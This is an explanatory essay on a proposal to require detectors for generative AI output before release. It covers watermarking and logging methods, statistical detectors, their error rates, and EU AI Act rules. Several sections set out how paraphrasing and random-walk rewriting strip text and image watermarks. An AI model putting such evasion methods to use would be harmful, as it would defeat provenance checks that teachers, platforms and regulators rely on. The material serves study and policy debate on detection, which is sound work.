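# Knott and Pedreschi's proposal to make detectability a condition for releasing generative AI

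## What the proposal requires and why

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, writes text, and Midjourney makes pictures. Most of these systems run on a foundation model, which is trained on a very large and varied body of data and can be used for many purposes. A foundation model for text, called a large language model, writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some developers keep their models on their own computers and sell access. Others publish the trained parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

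By 2023 the output of generative AI could pass for human work. In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) proposed that the law bar developers from releasing a generative model to the public until they have demonstrated a reliable detector for its output. A detector is a tool that estimates whether all or part of any item of content came from a given model. Alistair Knott is a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, and Dino Pedreschi is a computer scientist at the University of Pisa. Their ten coauthors include Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

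Three months before the article appeared in October, many of the same people had written a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that brings governments and experts together on AI policy. In that report, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) made a narrower proposal than the article's and gave broader reasons for it.

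### Who must do what

Under the October version, the organisation that develops the foundation model must demonstrate the detector before releasing the model, and anyone may use the detector free of charge once the model is released. In July the authors had added that the developer could limit how many queries a person makes, because someone who can repeatedly test a disguised text will soon learn which disguises work.

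For text, Knott and colleagues had in mind something like the plagiarism checkers that universities already use. A reader uploads a document. If it is short, the tool returns a probability that the model wrote it, with a confidence interval, and if it is very short, the tool may give no answer. In a longer document, the tool marks the passages that probably came from the model. It should treat a text as human-written if the writer took only a few scattered suggestions from an AI system, and as AI-generated if the suggestions are dense. Knott and colleagues give no number for the boundary between scattered and dense, although a great deal of writing now falls near it.

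The rule covers models for public use. It also covers private models whose output goes to the public, but not a model that a developer builds for one client and whose output stays inside that client's offices. Spelling checkers and simple image editors are exempt because they do not create content from scratch. The many firms that build products by giving special instructions to someone else's model are also exempt. For example, a company that turns a language model into a tutoring service does not have to provide a detector, because the underlying model's detector still works on the service's output. This keeps the number of regulated organisations small, since a few models underlie most products.

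The proposal covers text, images and audio. In July 2023 seven AI companies had promised the White House that they would watermark audio and visual content by hiding a pattern in it that a suitable tool can detect. Knott and colleagues welcomed the promise but thought it fell short, partly because it left out text and partly because it specified a technique. They wanted the law to require a reliable detector and let the developer choose how to provide it, which might be through a watermark, a private log of everything the model has produced, or a method not yet invented. Such a law would stay useful as techniques change, but its effect would depend almost entirely on the meaning of "reliable", and Knott and colleagues left the permissible error rate to whoever interprets the law.

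They also left open whether the rule should apply to models already in use, or to code that developers post on public repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face. They suggested that the rule should cover models according to how realistic their output is, not how complex they are, since developers can distil small, convincing models from large ones. But they set no threshold. They also did not settle who should run the tool that most readers would need. A teacher with a suspicious essay does not know which model to suspect, so she needs a service that queries the detectors of all the popular models at once and combines the answers. Knott and Pedreschi thought a company, a non-profit, an international regulator or the AI developers themselves might provide it. Without that service, the public would have a separate detector for each model, and each detector could rule out only its own model.

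### From a right to know to particular needs

In the July report, the condition applied only to a model that "advances the state of the art", and the authors concentrated on text. Their practical reasons ranged from cheating in schools to phishing. They also argued more generally that communication between people is an institution on which societies rest, and that a reader who takes machine-written text for a person's is "fundamentally misled". They concluded that people have a right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, and that detectors are needed to make that right enforceable.

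By October the proposal had changed in both scope and justification. The condition now covered any foundation model for public use, so regulators no longer had to define the state of the art. The change also closed an obvious gap, since a model one generation behind the best can still write a passable essay. Knott and colleagues now said only that one might argue for a right to know, and relied instead on what they called a more pragmatic argument, based on the needs of particular readers. A teacher wants to know how far a student has engaged with a text, and an employer how much work went into a contractor's report. A content moderator at a social media company wants to know whether a post belongs to a mass campaign. A patient or legal client wants to know whether anyone has checked the advice for errors.

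They compared this with food labels. Shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but for some products and kinds of sale their need is strong enough to justify making the producer tell them. The comparison supports the idea that producers should bear the cost of informing buyers. It fits less well in another respect, because legislators can require labels on packaged food and exempt restaurant meals, whereas the developer of a language model cannot know whether a given paragraph will end up in a classroom or a birthday card. Needs that arise only in particular settings are therefore used to justify a general rule, and the developer bears its cost even for the many texts whose origin nobody cares about.

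### The argument and its weak points

Set out in order, the case for the rule runs as follows.

1. Readers need to know whether a person or a machine produced the content they meet.
2. They cannot count on the people who spread AI content to disclose its origin.
3. As models improve, detection from the content alone will get harder.
4. Developers must therefore build their generators in a way that supports detection.
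5. The legal duty therefore belongs with those developers.

The need to know is most convincing in the classroom, where the origin of the essay is almost exactly what the teacher wants to find out. It is less convincing for the patient, who wants to know whether her doctor checked the advice. A detector would give the same result whether the doctor had gone through the letter line by line or never opened it. The employer is in much the same position. For both of them, a positive result is a reason to ask questions. The authors later described a similar use, in which the teacher talks to the student and the assessor queries the professional.

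Critics can also object that AI origin is a poor guide to harm or falsehood, since people write lies too and AI can produce accurate summaries. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) note in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* that Google's stated policy is to rank web pages by quality, whatever their origin. They base their case for detection on accountability rather than quality. Schools, courts, newspapers and professions have ways of holding people accountable for what they write. With AI generation, people can get round these by delivering work they did not produce and may not understand, and one person can put out far more of it than before.

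That is a good answer where an institution relies on the effort or accountability behind a text. It is less helpful to someone who lands on an anonymous web page and wants to know whether it is true. In a later essay, *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, members of the group acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to separate useful AI content from what they call slop. They regard identifying AI content as the first step. They also cite a *Wired* investigation that put the AI-generated share of posts on the publishing platform Medium at 47%. When the share is that high, knowing that a post is AI-generated does little to show whether it deserves suspicion.

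The proposal's strongest premise is that people who spread AI-generated content cannot be relied on to disclose its origin. Laws in force or in draft in 2023 required chatbots to identify themselves in some settings, and the draft EU AI Act required people who publish deepfakes to label them. But a chatbot's label is lost when someone copies the text out of its window, and a student who hands in a machine-written essay is very unlikely to say so. The same premise also weakens the case for requiring detectors, because someone willing to hide a text's origin may also be willing to disguise the text or switch to a model that has no detector. The rule is therefore likely to do most about casual concealment, which may well be the larger part of the problem in schools, and least about organised deception.

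Knott and colleagues base their premise about detection from content alone on the idea that the better a model imitates human work, the fewer differences remain for a detector to find. If that is right, someone has to add a trace to content when it is generated or keep a record of it. An alternative is to authenticate human work, using signed information that travels with a file from the camera or word processor onwards. Knott and colleagues favour this as a supplement. It cannot easily replace detectors, because it requires simultaneous support from camera makers, publishers and platforms, and because copying a file often strips the information out. Since this alternative exists, "must" in the fourth step is a little too strong, but the developer's route involves far fewer parties.

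Being able to provide a detector does not by itself oblige a developer to pay for one, but Knott and Pedreschi argue that the expense is tolerable. Small companies could build on open-source detectors, states could pay for research, and a free detector might earn money from advertising. They weigh the expense against what teachers already spend on checking essays and what disinformation may do to elections. They added a better reason in 2024, which is that only the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, can see the prompts. If a user writes a page and asks the model to tidy it, the provider can leave out the watermark, whereas an outside detector has only the finished page. This reasoning fits a company that runs its own model, but a developer that has published the weights controls neither the prompts nor the output. By 2024 Knott and Pedreschi wanted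 regulation to stop the open release of the most capable models.

### Why a law

In July 2023 Knott and colleagues expected some companies, but not all, to supply detectors voluntarily. Their main precedent, OpenAI's release of GPT-2, supports this expectation, though not quite in the way they use it. OpenAI released this early language model in stages during 2019, with a restricted version in February, a larger one in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, the company and outside partners studied how people might misuse it, and much of that work concerned detection. Human judges did badly, especially on samples picked for being humanlike. Trained classifiers did better, with accuracy of about 95% on texts of some 200 words but as low as 74% on text from full versions of the model that researchers had adapted to a particular domain.

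OpenAI never made a working detector a precondition for releasing GPT-2, and its researchers were unsure whether automatic detection would remain feasible. With GPT-3 and its successors, the company consulted some outside groups but published no comparable record. GPT-2 is therefore a precedent for studying detection before a release, but hardly for making the release depend on the result. It better supports Knott and Pedreschi's other point, that a company can drop a voluntary practice as soon as it releases its next product.

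A second episode from OpenAI supports the case for compulsion more directly. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had a watermark for ChatGPT's text but had not released it. The technology site BGR explained that the tool would slightly change how the model picks tokens, leaving a pattern in the text. Staff had debated the tool for roughly two years, and it had been ready for release for about one, according to the Journal's opening lines, quoted in OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. Knott and colleagues cite the tool's reported performance as "99.9% effective" on sufficiently long texts. That is an internal figure, and "effective" is imprecise, because a detector can catch nearly every watermarked text and still wrongly flag some human writing.

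The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the newspaper's account of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. People worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT's own users, 69% thought it would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It wrote that the watermark held up against local changes such as paraphrasing, but that anyone could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

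Those reasons deserve weight, and the second is a real drawback of any working detector. Still, the survey result reflects a problem that no single company can solve. A firm that adds a watermark first risks losing customers to one that does not, even if most of the public wants both to add one. Willison drew a harsher conclusion, that with several capable models on the market a watermark is both a competitive disadvantage and useless, since a determined cheat will use another model. A law that binds every provider removes the competitive disadvantage, but whether it also stops cheats depends on how many models without detectors remain easily available.

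Knott and Pedreschi's group also hoped that developers' self-interest would help. A model gets worse when its developer retrains it indiscriminately on its own output, an effect called model collapse, so developers have reason to recognise AI content and keep it out of their training data. But Knott and colleagues concede in a footnote that companies may want some AI-generated training data, for instance to fill gaps or correct biases. And a company that wants to clean its data needs a detector only for itself, so this incentive gives it no reason to provide one to the public.

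Voluntary action has gone furthest with pictures and sound. OpenAI began attaching signed records of origin to its images in 2024. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it announced a public tool for checking images, which it extended to audio in July 2026. But the Substack writer mvidmar cites an analysis of 50 widely used AI systems in which only 38% had adequate watermarking.

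OpenAI held back a text watermark for years and introduced one only after EU law required AI output to be detectable. That duty, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026. Anthropic, another large American developer, then prepared to watermark the text of its Claude models, according to ACS's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. OpenAI followed on 5 October with a text watermark that it presented as a response to the Act in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that ChatGPT users in the EU get the watermark by default and those elsewhere do not. Business customers anywhere can switch it on. OpenAI did not, however, give the public the free detection tool that Knott and Pedreschi's group had asked for. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can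 apply to use its text detector, a limit OpenAI attributes to the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

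## Building a detector for a model's output

Statistical detectors look for features typical of AI text and need no help from the provider. Knott and colleagues expected them to fail as models improved, but thought watermarks and logs would keep working. Several large providers have since adopted watermarks, and the best statistical detectors have done better than Knott and colleagues expected.

### Watermarks

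A language model gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a probability of coming next, and the software then draws one at random using those probabilities. A text watermark alters that draw. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme that most later research builds on, which works in four steps.

1. Before each draw, the software combines a key with the preceding token and feeds the result to a random number generator.
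2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, with a fraction γ of the tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws as usual.
4. Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the lists for each position in a text and counts the green tokens.

The detector does not need to run the model, so checking is cheap. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will pick green tokens about a fraction γ of the time. For a text of T tokens, the detector measures how far the count departs from that expectation:

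z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the text has 200 tokens. A human writer should produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 130 are green, z is 4.2, a score that about one human text in 100,000 would reach by chance. In a text of 25 tokens, the same share of green tokens gives a z of only 1.5, which about one human text in 15 would reach. Even with a good scheme, a detector therefore needs a long enough passage.

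With the threshold at z = 4, the theoretical false positive rate is 3 in 100,000. At that setting, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token passages from a small open model. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had little choice of words. After "Barack", for example, a model will almost always write "Obama", whichever list the name is on, so that word gives the detector no evidence. The scheme also lowers the quality of the text, because it pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have used less often. Increasing the bonus makes the text easier to detect but lowers its quality further.

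Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text largely avoids that drawback. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only the source of randomness for the draw. The software combines the key with the last four tokens and uses the result to give every candidate token a series of scores, each 0 or 1. It then chooses a token by tournament. In a three-round version, it draws eight candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them. The candidate with the higher first score in each pair advances, and ties are broken at random. The four winners are paired and compared on their second scores, the last two are compared on their third, and the final winner goes into the text. To test a text, the detector recomputes the tokens' scores and averages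 them. The average is about 0.5 for ordinary writing and somewhat higher for watermarked writing.

This does not distort the text on average, because both members of a pair come from the model's own distribution and, across all possible keys, each is equally likely to win. Using three or more candidates in each match strengthens the watermark but loses that balance. Google tested the balanced version on live users by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates of the watermarked and unwatermarked models differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also had no significant preference. In a separate speed test, a 30-round tournament added 0.57% to the time a smaller model took to produce each token.

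Quality and computing cost are therefore weak reasons for a provider to refuse. The commercial risk that OpenAI found in its survey is a better one. Watermarks may also get weaker as models improve, which bears on Knott and Pedreschi's argument. A watermark depends on the model having a choice of words, and Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word. Statistical detectors were also expected to get weaker as models improved, but for a different reason.

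The scoring method also matters. Google's team also offered a detector that learns from sample texts how to weigh the scores. *TextSeal* (2026), which treats SynthID-Text as the state of the art, reports that this trained detector performs much worse on kinds of text it has not seen, so a provider would have to retrain it for each new setting.

### Claude's watermark

The Claude watermark that Anthropic described in August 2026 is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) is fairly frank about the limits:

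- Short passages contain too few choices for a confident result.
- Factual passages carry less of the watermark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct.
- Code carries less as well, although the comments in it can be marked.
- If Claude only corrects the grammar of a person's text, the corrections may be too few to register.
- Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it.

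A positive result means only that Claude probably had a part in the text. It cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original. A teacher could easily misread the result when a student drafts in one language and submits Claude's translation.

By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for older Claude models too, though six of them may not carry the mark reliably under non-default settings. The detector, like OpenAI's, was closed to the general public, but Anthropic offered a private preview to regulators, news media, fact-checkers, educational organisations and some others. Outsiders have little means of checking the watermark themselves. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) audited Claude without the key; a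 published test never found the watermark, and a redesigned one was inconclusive. Under a law that requires developers to demonstrate a detector, an assessor would therefore need access to the detector itself.

### What rewriting does to a watermark

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase whole paragraphs and ran 300-token watermarked passages through it. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. A light paraphrase cut detection of the green-list watermark from 100% to 97%, and the heaviest cut it to 57%. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues paraphrased passages repeatedly, and detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters rated 89% of the repeated paraphrases good for grammar or text quality, but only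 about 70% good for preserving the content. Repeated paraphrasing therefore suits spam better than work in which the details matter.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), who invented the green-list scheme, were more hopeful in a follow-up study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They argue that paraphrases usually keep some phrases of the original, so rewriting dilutes a watermark without removing it completely. A detector can make up for the dilution with more text, but the amount it needs rises steeply. In the worked example above, where 65% of the tokens are green, a detector needs about 180 tokens to reach z = 4. If rewriting lowers the share to 55%, it needs 1,600. When volunteers rewrote passages by hand to remove the watermark, the detector still found it after an average of 800 tokens, or roughly 600 English words, with a false positive rate of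 1 in 100,000.

The two sides also measured success differently. For machine paraphrases, Kirchenbauer and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It covers every threshold, including those at which the detector would accuse many human writers. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still miss most AI texts when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of human ones. The less favorable figures from Krishna's and Sadasivan's groups are therefore more relevant to a teacher.

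Changing the text can still weaken detection of newer watermarks. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports tests of SynthID-Text on Google's open model Gemma 2, with examples in which paraphrasing and summarising weakened detection. Rijo reported a 17% detection rate for OpenAI's text watermark after a quarter of the words were changed.

There are also theoretical grounds for thinking that no scheme will solve it completely. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, define a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without badly damaging the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

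- The attacker can judge whether an altered output answers the prompt as well as the original did.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them can reach the whole range of good answers.

If false positives are rare, watermarked texts can make up only a small part of all the good answers to a prompt. An attacker who keeps moving from one good answer to another will therefore almost certainly reach an unmarked one eventually. The attacker does not need the key and does not have to preserve the meaning, since a different essay that would earn the same grade is good enough. In a test on the open model Llama 2, the attack cut the average z-score of the green-list watermark from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the original texts only slightly better.

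The first assumption is plausible because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, and it becomes more plausible as models improve. The second is less certain for a long technical document, where small changes can introduce errors and good answers may differ greatly from one another. In any case, the theorem concerns determined attackers. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks, which survive only specified kinds of change, can still make cheating less convenient and keep AI text out of training data. Weak watermarks may therefore be enough for casual concealment, where Knott and Pedreschi's rule would help most.

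A picture has more room for a watermark than a page of text because software can slightly change a very large number of pixel values without a viewer noticing. Some sentences also allow only one correct next word, a limit that pictures don't have. Google uses its SynthID system on photos, audio and video as well as text, according to UNU, the United Nations University. For image files, Anthropic has instead chosen provenance metadata, the signed records that copying often strips out. It offers a free public tool to read them. Image watermarks can still be removed, as Zhang and colleagues showed by using the same general attack to remove two of them with only minor loss of quality.

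### Logs of a model's output

A provider that keeps a log of its model's output can detect that output without altering it. In the method of Krishna and colleagues, the provider stores every text its model produces. When someone submits a passage, software searches the store for the closest match and reports the passage as AI-generated if the similarity exceeds a threshold. An unaltered copy always matches, and a paraphrase usually does too because it keeps the content and many of the words. The researchers tried two search methods, and an ordinary keyword search worked better than one that compares meanings.

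They tested the idea on stores of 15 million AI-generated passages, again allowing 1% false positives. The log detected 97% of paraphrases when the passages resembled books and 80% when they resembled Wikipedia articles. On a smaller set of answers to questions, it detected 98% of the heaviest paraphrases of GPT-2's output, while the green-list watermark detected 56%. Repeated paraphrasing reduces detection further. Sadasivan and colleagues lowered the log's accuracy from 100% to below 60% with five rounds. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that, under attack, longer texts improve detection less for logs than for watermarks.

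Storage is the smallest obstacle to keeping a searchable record of a model's output. Krishna and colleagues estimated from ChatGPT's traffic in 2023, about 2 billion visits a month, that its output would take up 5 terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard drive. Accuracy at that scale is more doubtful, because a larger store is more likely to contain something close to what a person has written independently. When the store grew from 1 million to 15 million entries, detection of paraphrases fell by only one percentage point for the book passages but by almost ten for the encyclopedia passages. ChatGPT would have produced more than 100 times as many entries in a single month of 2023 as the largest store they tested. They suggest that a teacher could search only the weeks in which students were working on an assignment, but this would not help with a web page of unknown date.

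Privacy is harder to deal with. A provider has to keep everyone's conversations, and even a detector that returns only yes or no reveals something about them, because a person can submit a guess at what someone else's document contains and learn whether the model has written anything like it. Krishna and colleagues recommend restricting access to trusted users such as teachers and limiting the number of queries, which conflicts with the free public tool in Knott and Pedreschi's proposal. They also argue that detection could justify overriding a user's right under European data protection law to have personal data erased, though regulators may well disagree with their reading of the law.

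A log can also lead the detector to flag text that a person wrote. Models sometimes reproduce famous texts such as the Gettysburg Address, which the detector would then attribute to the model. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that a malicious teacher could frame a student by having the model paraphrase the student's essay, because the log would then contain a close match. The detector flagged the human original every time. The same could happen without malice if a student asks the model to polish a finished draft. A provider could guard against this by also storing prompts and checking whether the text came from the user, but it would then hold even more private material.

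### Statistical detectors

In 2023 the evidence supported Knott and colleagues' pessimism about statistical detectors. Krishna and colleagues tested DetectGPT, a leading research tool, at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 70% of passages from GPT-2 but only 14% from a larger model, OPT-13B. OpenAI's classifier caught 30% of passages from GPT-3.5, and the company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

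Two years later, the best commercial tool did far better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared detectors at the University of Chicago. They used 1,992 human passages, ranging from restaurant reviews to novel excerpts, and AI counterparts from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. Chicago Booth, the university's business school, says they tested three commercial detectors and one open-source model on texts from under 50 words to about 1,000. Only Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, kept false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. BFI's summary of the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports near-zero error rates for Pangram, whereas open-source detection labelled up to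 78% of human text as AI-generated.

A newer evaluation is much less favourable. Researchers at the University of Florida concluded that commercial detectors are unreliable and easy to circumvent, according to FICS Research's *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026). After what they call a simple tweak to the language model, the detectors could no longer tell its output from human writing. This is compatible with the Chicago finding, because the Chicago researchers tested text that models produced when asked for something similar to the human originals, while the Florida group also tested an altered model. A statistical detector can thus be very accurate on the ordinary output of popular models but of little use against someone who alters a model to evade detection.

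Sadasivan and colleagues offered a mathematical reason to expect such detectors to get worse over time. For any detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV, the total variation distance between human and AI text, is the largest possible gap between the probability that an AI text falls into some class of texts and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.2, even the best possible detector cannot exceed an AUROC of 0.68.

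The inequality is a theorem, but the forecast also assumes that better models bring TV down. Sadasivan's group supported this assumption with experiments on artificial data and on four sizes of GPT-2, for which they had to reduce the vocabulary to five groups of tokens to measure TV. That is thin evidence about modern assistants, and the Chicago results count against the assumption. A detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate can never exceed TV, so near-zero error rates imply that TV was close to 1 for the texts in that study. The models of 2025 were far more capable than GPT-2, yet their writing was still easy to tell from a person's, probably because developers train assistants to give answers that people rate highly rather than to reproduce the whole range of human writing. Anthropic, for example, mentions that AI models overuse the word "quietly". But as Sadasivan and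 colleagues point out, someone can train a model to imitate a particular group of writers, and the inequality would then start to limit how well detectors work. Watermarks are less affected because they deliberately make AI text different from human text, which keeps TV high.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the limit applies to a single sample. As a detector sees more independent samples from the same source, small differences add up and the best possible AUROC approaches 1. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV, the distance between human and AI text, roughly quadruples that number. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two samples instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Their result also covers samples that depend on one another, such as sentences on the same topic,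 but the detector then needs more of them.

This reply helps a content moderator, who can examine hundreds of posts from one account. It helps less with a single essay, and it fails if the samples do not share a source, as when a student writes half the paragraphs and a model writes the rest. It also gives no method for building the detector, since the mathematics concerns an ideal detector for which both distributions are known exactly.

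Knott and colleagues' rule lets the developer choose the technique, so a provider could in principle satisfy it with a statistical detector, perhaps one licensed from a company such as Pangram. The provider would then not have to alter the model's word choices, as watermarking requires, or store conversations, as logging requires. But a new model may write differently from earlier ones, so the provider would have to retest the detector on each new model before its release.

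## Judging whether a detector is good enough

A law that lets developers choose their own detection method needs a standard for how well the method must work, which Knott and colleagues give only in outline. The developer must test the detector on AI-generated and human-made content that was not in its training data. The detector must also be reliable "in the current adversarial context", that is, against the evasion methods people are using at the time. Any detector will still flag some human work as AI-generated (false positives) and miss some AI content (false negatives). Knott and colleagues leave the limits on these errors out of the law itself because the right limits will change as detection and evasion improve.

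In 2024 Knott and colleagues added that the main aim should be to keep false positives low. A false negative misleads a reader, but a false positive can ruin an innocent person's reputation and, if a platform then restricts the post, may infringe their freedom of expression. They expected a technical standard, not the text of the law, to define reliability in Europe. They therefore gave regulators a priority but no numerical threshold. Even a threshold would not be enough to judge a detector, because the same detector can be trustworthy in one setting and misleading in another.

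### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-generated texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A university runs it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-generated. The detector flags 95 of those and 9 of the 900 human essays, so a flag is right 91% of the time. A magazine editor then runs it on 10,000 submissions, of which again only 100 are AI-generated. It flags 95 of those and 99 human submissions, so a flag is right only 49% of the time. In general,

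share of flags that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of texts that are AI-generated, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate.

When p is small, f matters much more than t. If the developer raises the threshold so that the detector catches only 80% of AI texts but wrongly flags just 1 human text in 1,000, then 89% of the editor's flags will be right, but 20 AI submissions will get through instead of 5. This gives Knott and colleagues' priority a mathematical justification as well as a moral one. That priority matters most for their recommendation that social media companies check every post. At a false positive rate of 1%, a platform that checks ten million human posts will wrongly label 100,000 of them.

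Evasion also makes a detector's flags less reliable. If everyone who sent the editor an AI text first altered it enough to cut the detection rate to 17%, as in Rijo's report on OpenAI's watermark, only 15% of the original detector's flags would be correct. A developer who tests only unaltered output will miss this effect.

The problem gets worse when a public tool combines several detectors, which it must do if readers don't know which model may have written a text. If twenty independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 1%, a human text has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of passing them all, so the combined tool wrongly flags about 18% of human texts. At the university, it would flag about 164 human essays and 96 AI ones, and only 37% of its flags would be right. To bring the combined rate down to 1%, each detector would have to flag no more than about 1 human text in 2,000. By the same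 arithmetic, a student who writes twenty essays over a degree, each checked by a single detector with a 1% false positive rate, has about an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

It is fair to assume that errors are independent for watermarks with unrelated keys. Statistical detectors are more likely to err on the same texts, such as very formulaic ones, which lowers the combined error rate but concentrates the errors on particular writers.

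### Uneven errors and shared authorship

Knott and colleagues want someone to check that detectors do not produce more false positives for some demographic groups than for others. An average false positive rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for nine in ten writers and 5.5% for the rest. This concern applies mainly to statistical detectors, since a chance match with a watermark's secret key should have little to do with who the writer is. But watermarks can still affect groups unequally, as OpenAI warned about people who use AI to write in a second language. An audit of false positives would miss this effect, because the detector is right that a model processed the text.

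A tester can't calculate an error rate without knowing which texts count as human, and this is hard to decide when people and AI write together. Knott and colleagues would count a text as human if a user wrote it and then asked GPT to tidy it up. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams could add an AI watermark to their own press releases just by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. By Knott and colleagues' definition, flagging such a press release as AI-generated would be a false positive, even though the detector had correctly found Claude's watermark.

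Knott and colleagues hoped that providers would leave the watermark off in such cases, but Anthropic applies its watermark to all text that a supported model generates. Its detector therefore tests for something different from what a teacher or employer usually wants to know. A regulator would have to choose which of the two a detector should test for before setting any limit on errors.

### The duty in EU law

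Article 50(2) of the AI Act is the closest provision in European law to the proposal. It requires providers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Recital 133 justifies this duty much as Knott and colleagues justify their proposal, on the grounds that AI content is becoming "increasingly hard for humans to distinguish" from other content.

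The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) fill in much of the detail, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The table compares the proposal with the Commission's reading of the Act.

| Requirement | The 2023 proposal | Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The developer of a foundation model for public use; firms that build on it are exempt | The provider of each generative system, including a firm that sells a chatbot under its own name, though it may rely on the model developer's marks |
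| What the provider must supply | A reliable detector, by any method | Machine-readable marks and a means of detecting them |
| What content counts | Text, images and audio | Text, images, audio and video, but not source code or very short outputs |
| Light editing by AI | Counts as human work | Exempt if the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input |
| When the duty applies | Before release | At the latest when the system goes on the market |
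| If no reliable detector exists | The model stays unreleased | The provider does what is technically feasible |

The last row shows the most important difference. The Commission interprets "technically feasible" as what a provider can implement with currently available technology. Feasibility does not depend on the individual company, so a provider cannot use its own lack of money or skill as an excuse, but it does not have to use a method that nobody has developed yet. A mediocre text watermark may therefore satisfy the Act if it is the best available, but Knott and colleagues' rule could still keep the model off the market.

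Article 50(2) therefore imposes a duty on marketed systems but sets no test before release. A provider decides for itself that its marks and detector are adequate and puts the system on sale, and the authorities can intervene later. Knott and colleagues' rule would require a demonstration before release, although they do not name a body to judge it.

The Act also splits what Knott and colleagues call reliability into two requirements. In the Commission's reading, "reliable" refers to accuracy on unaltered content, and "robust" refers to accuracy after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks. A provider must meet both requirements, but the Commission doesn't set an error rate for either. It does, however, require providers to make a means of detection available as well as mark their output.

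The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission, and that grace period has now ended. Jarovsky (2026) explained in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a provider that does not mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that small and medium-sized firms face lower fines.

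### What the EU Code adds

Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). Pedreschi was a vice-chair of the working group that drafted its section for providers. A company that signs the Code learns fairly precisely what the authorities will look for, though signing does not prove compliance.

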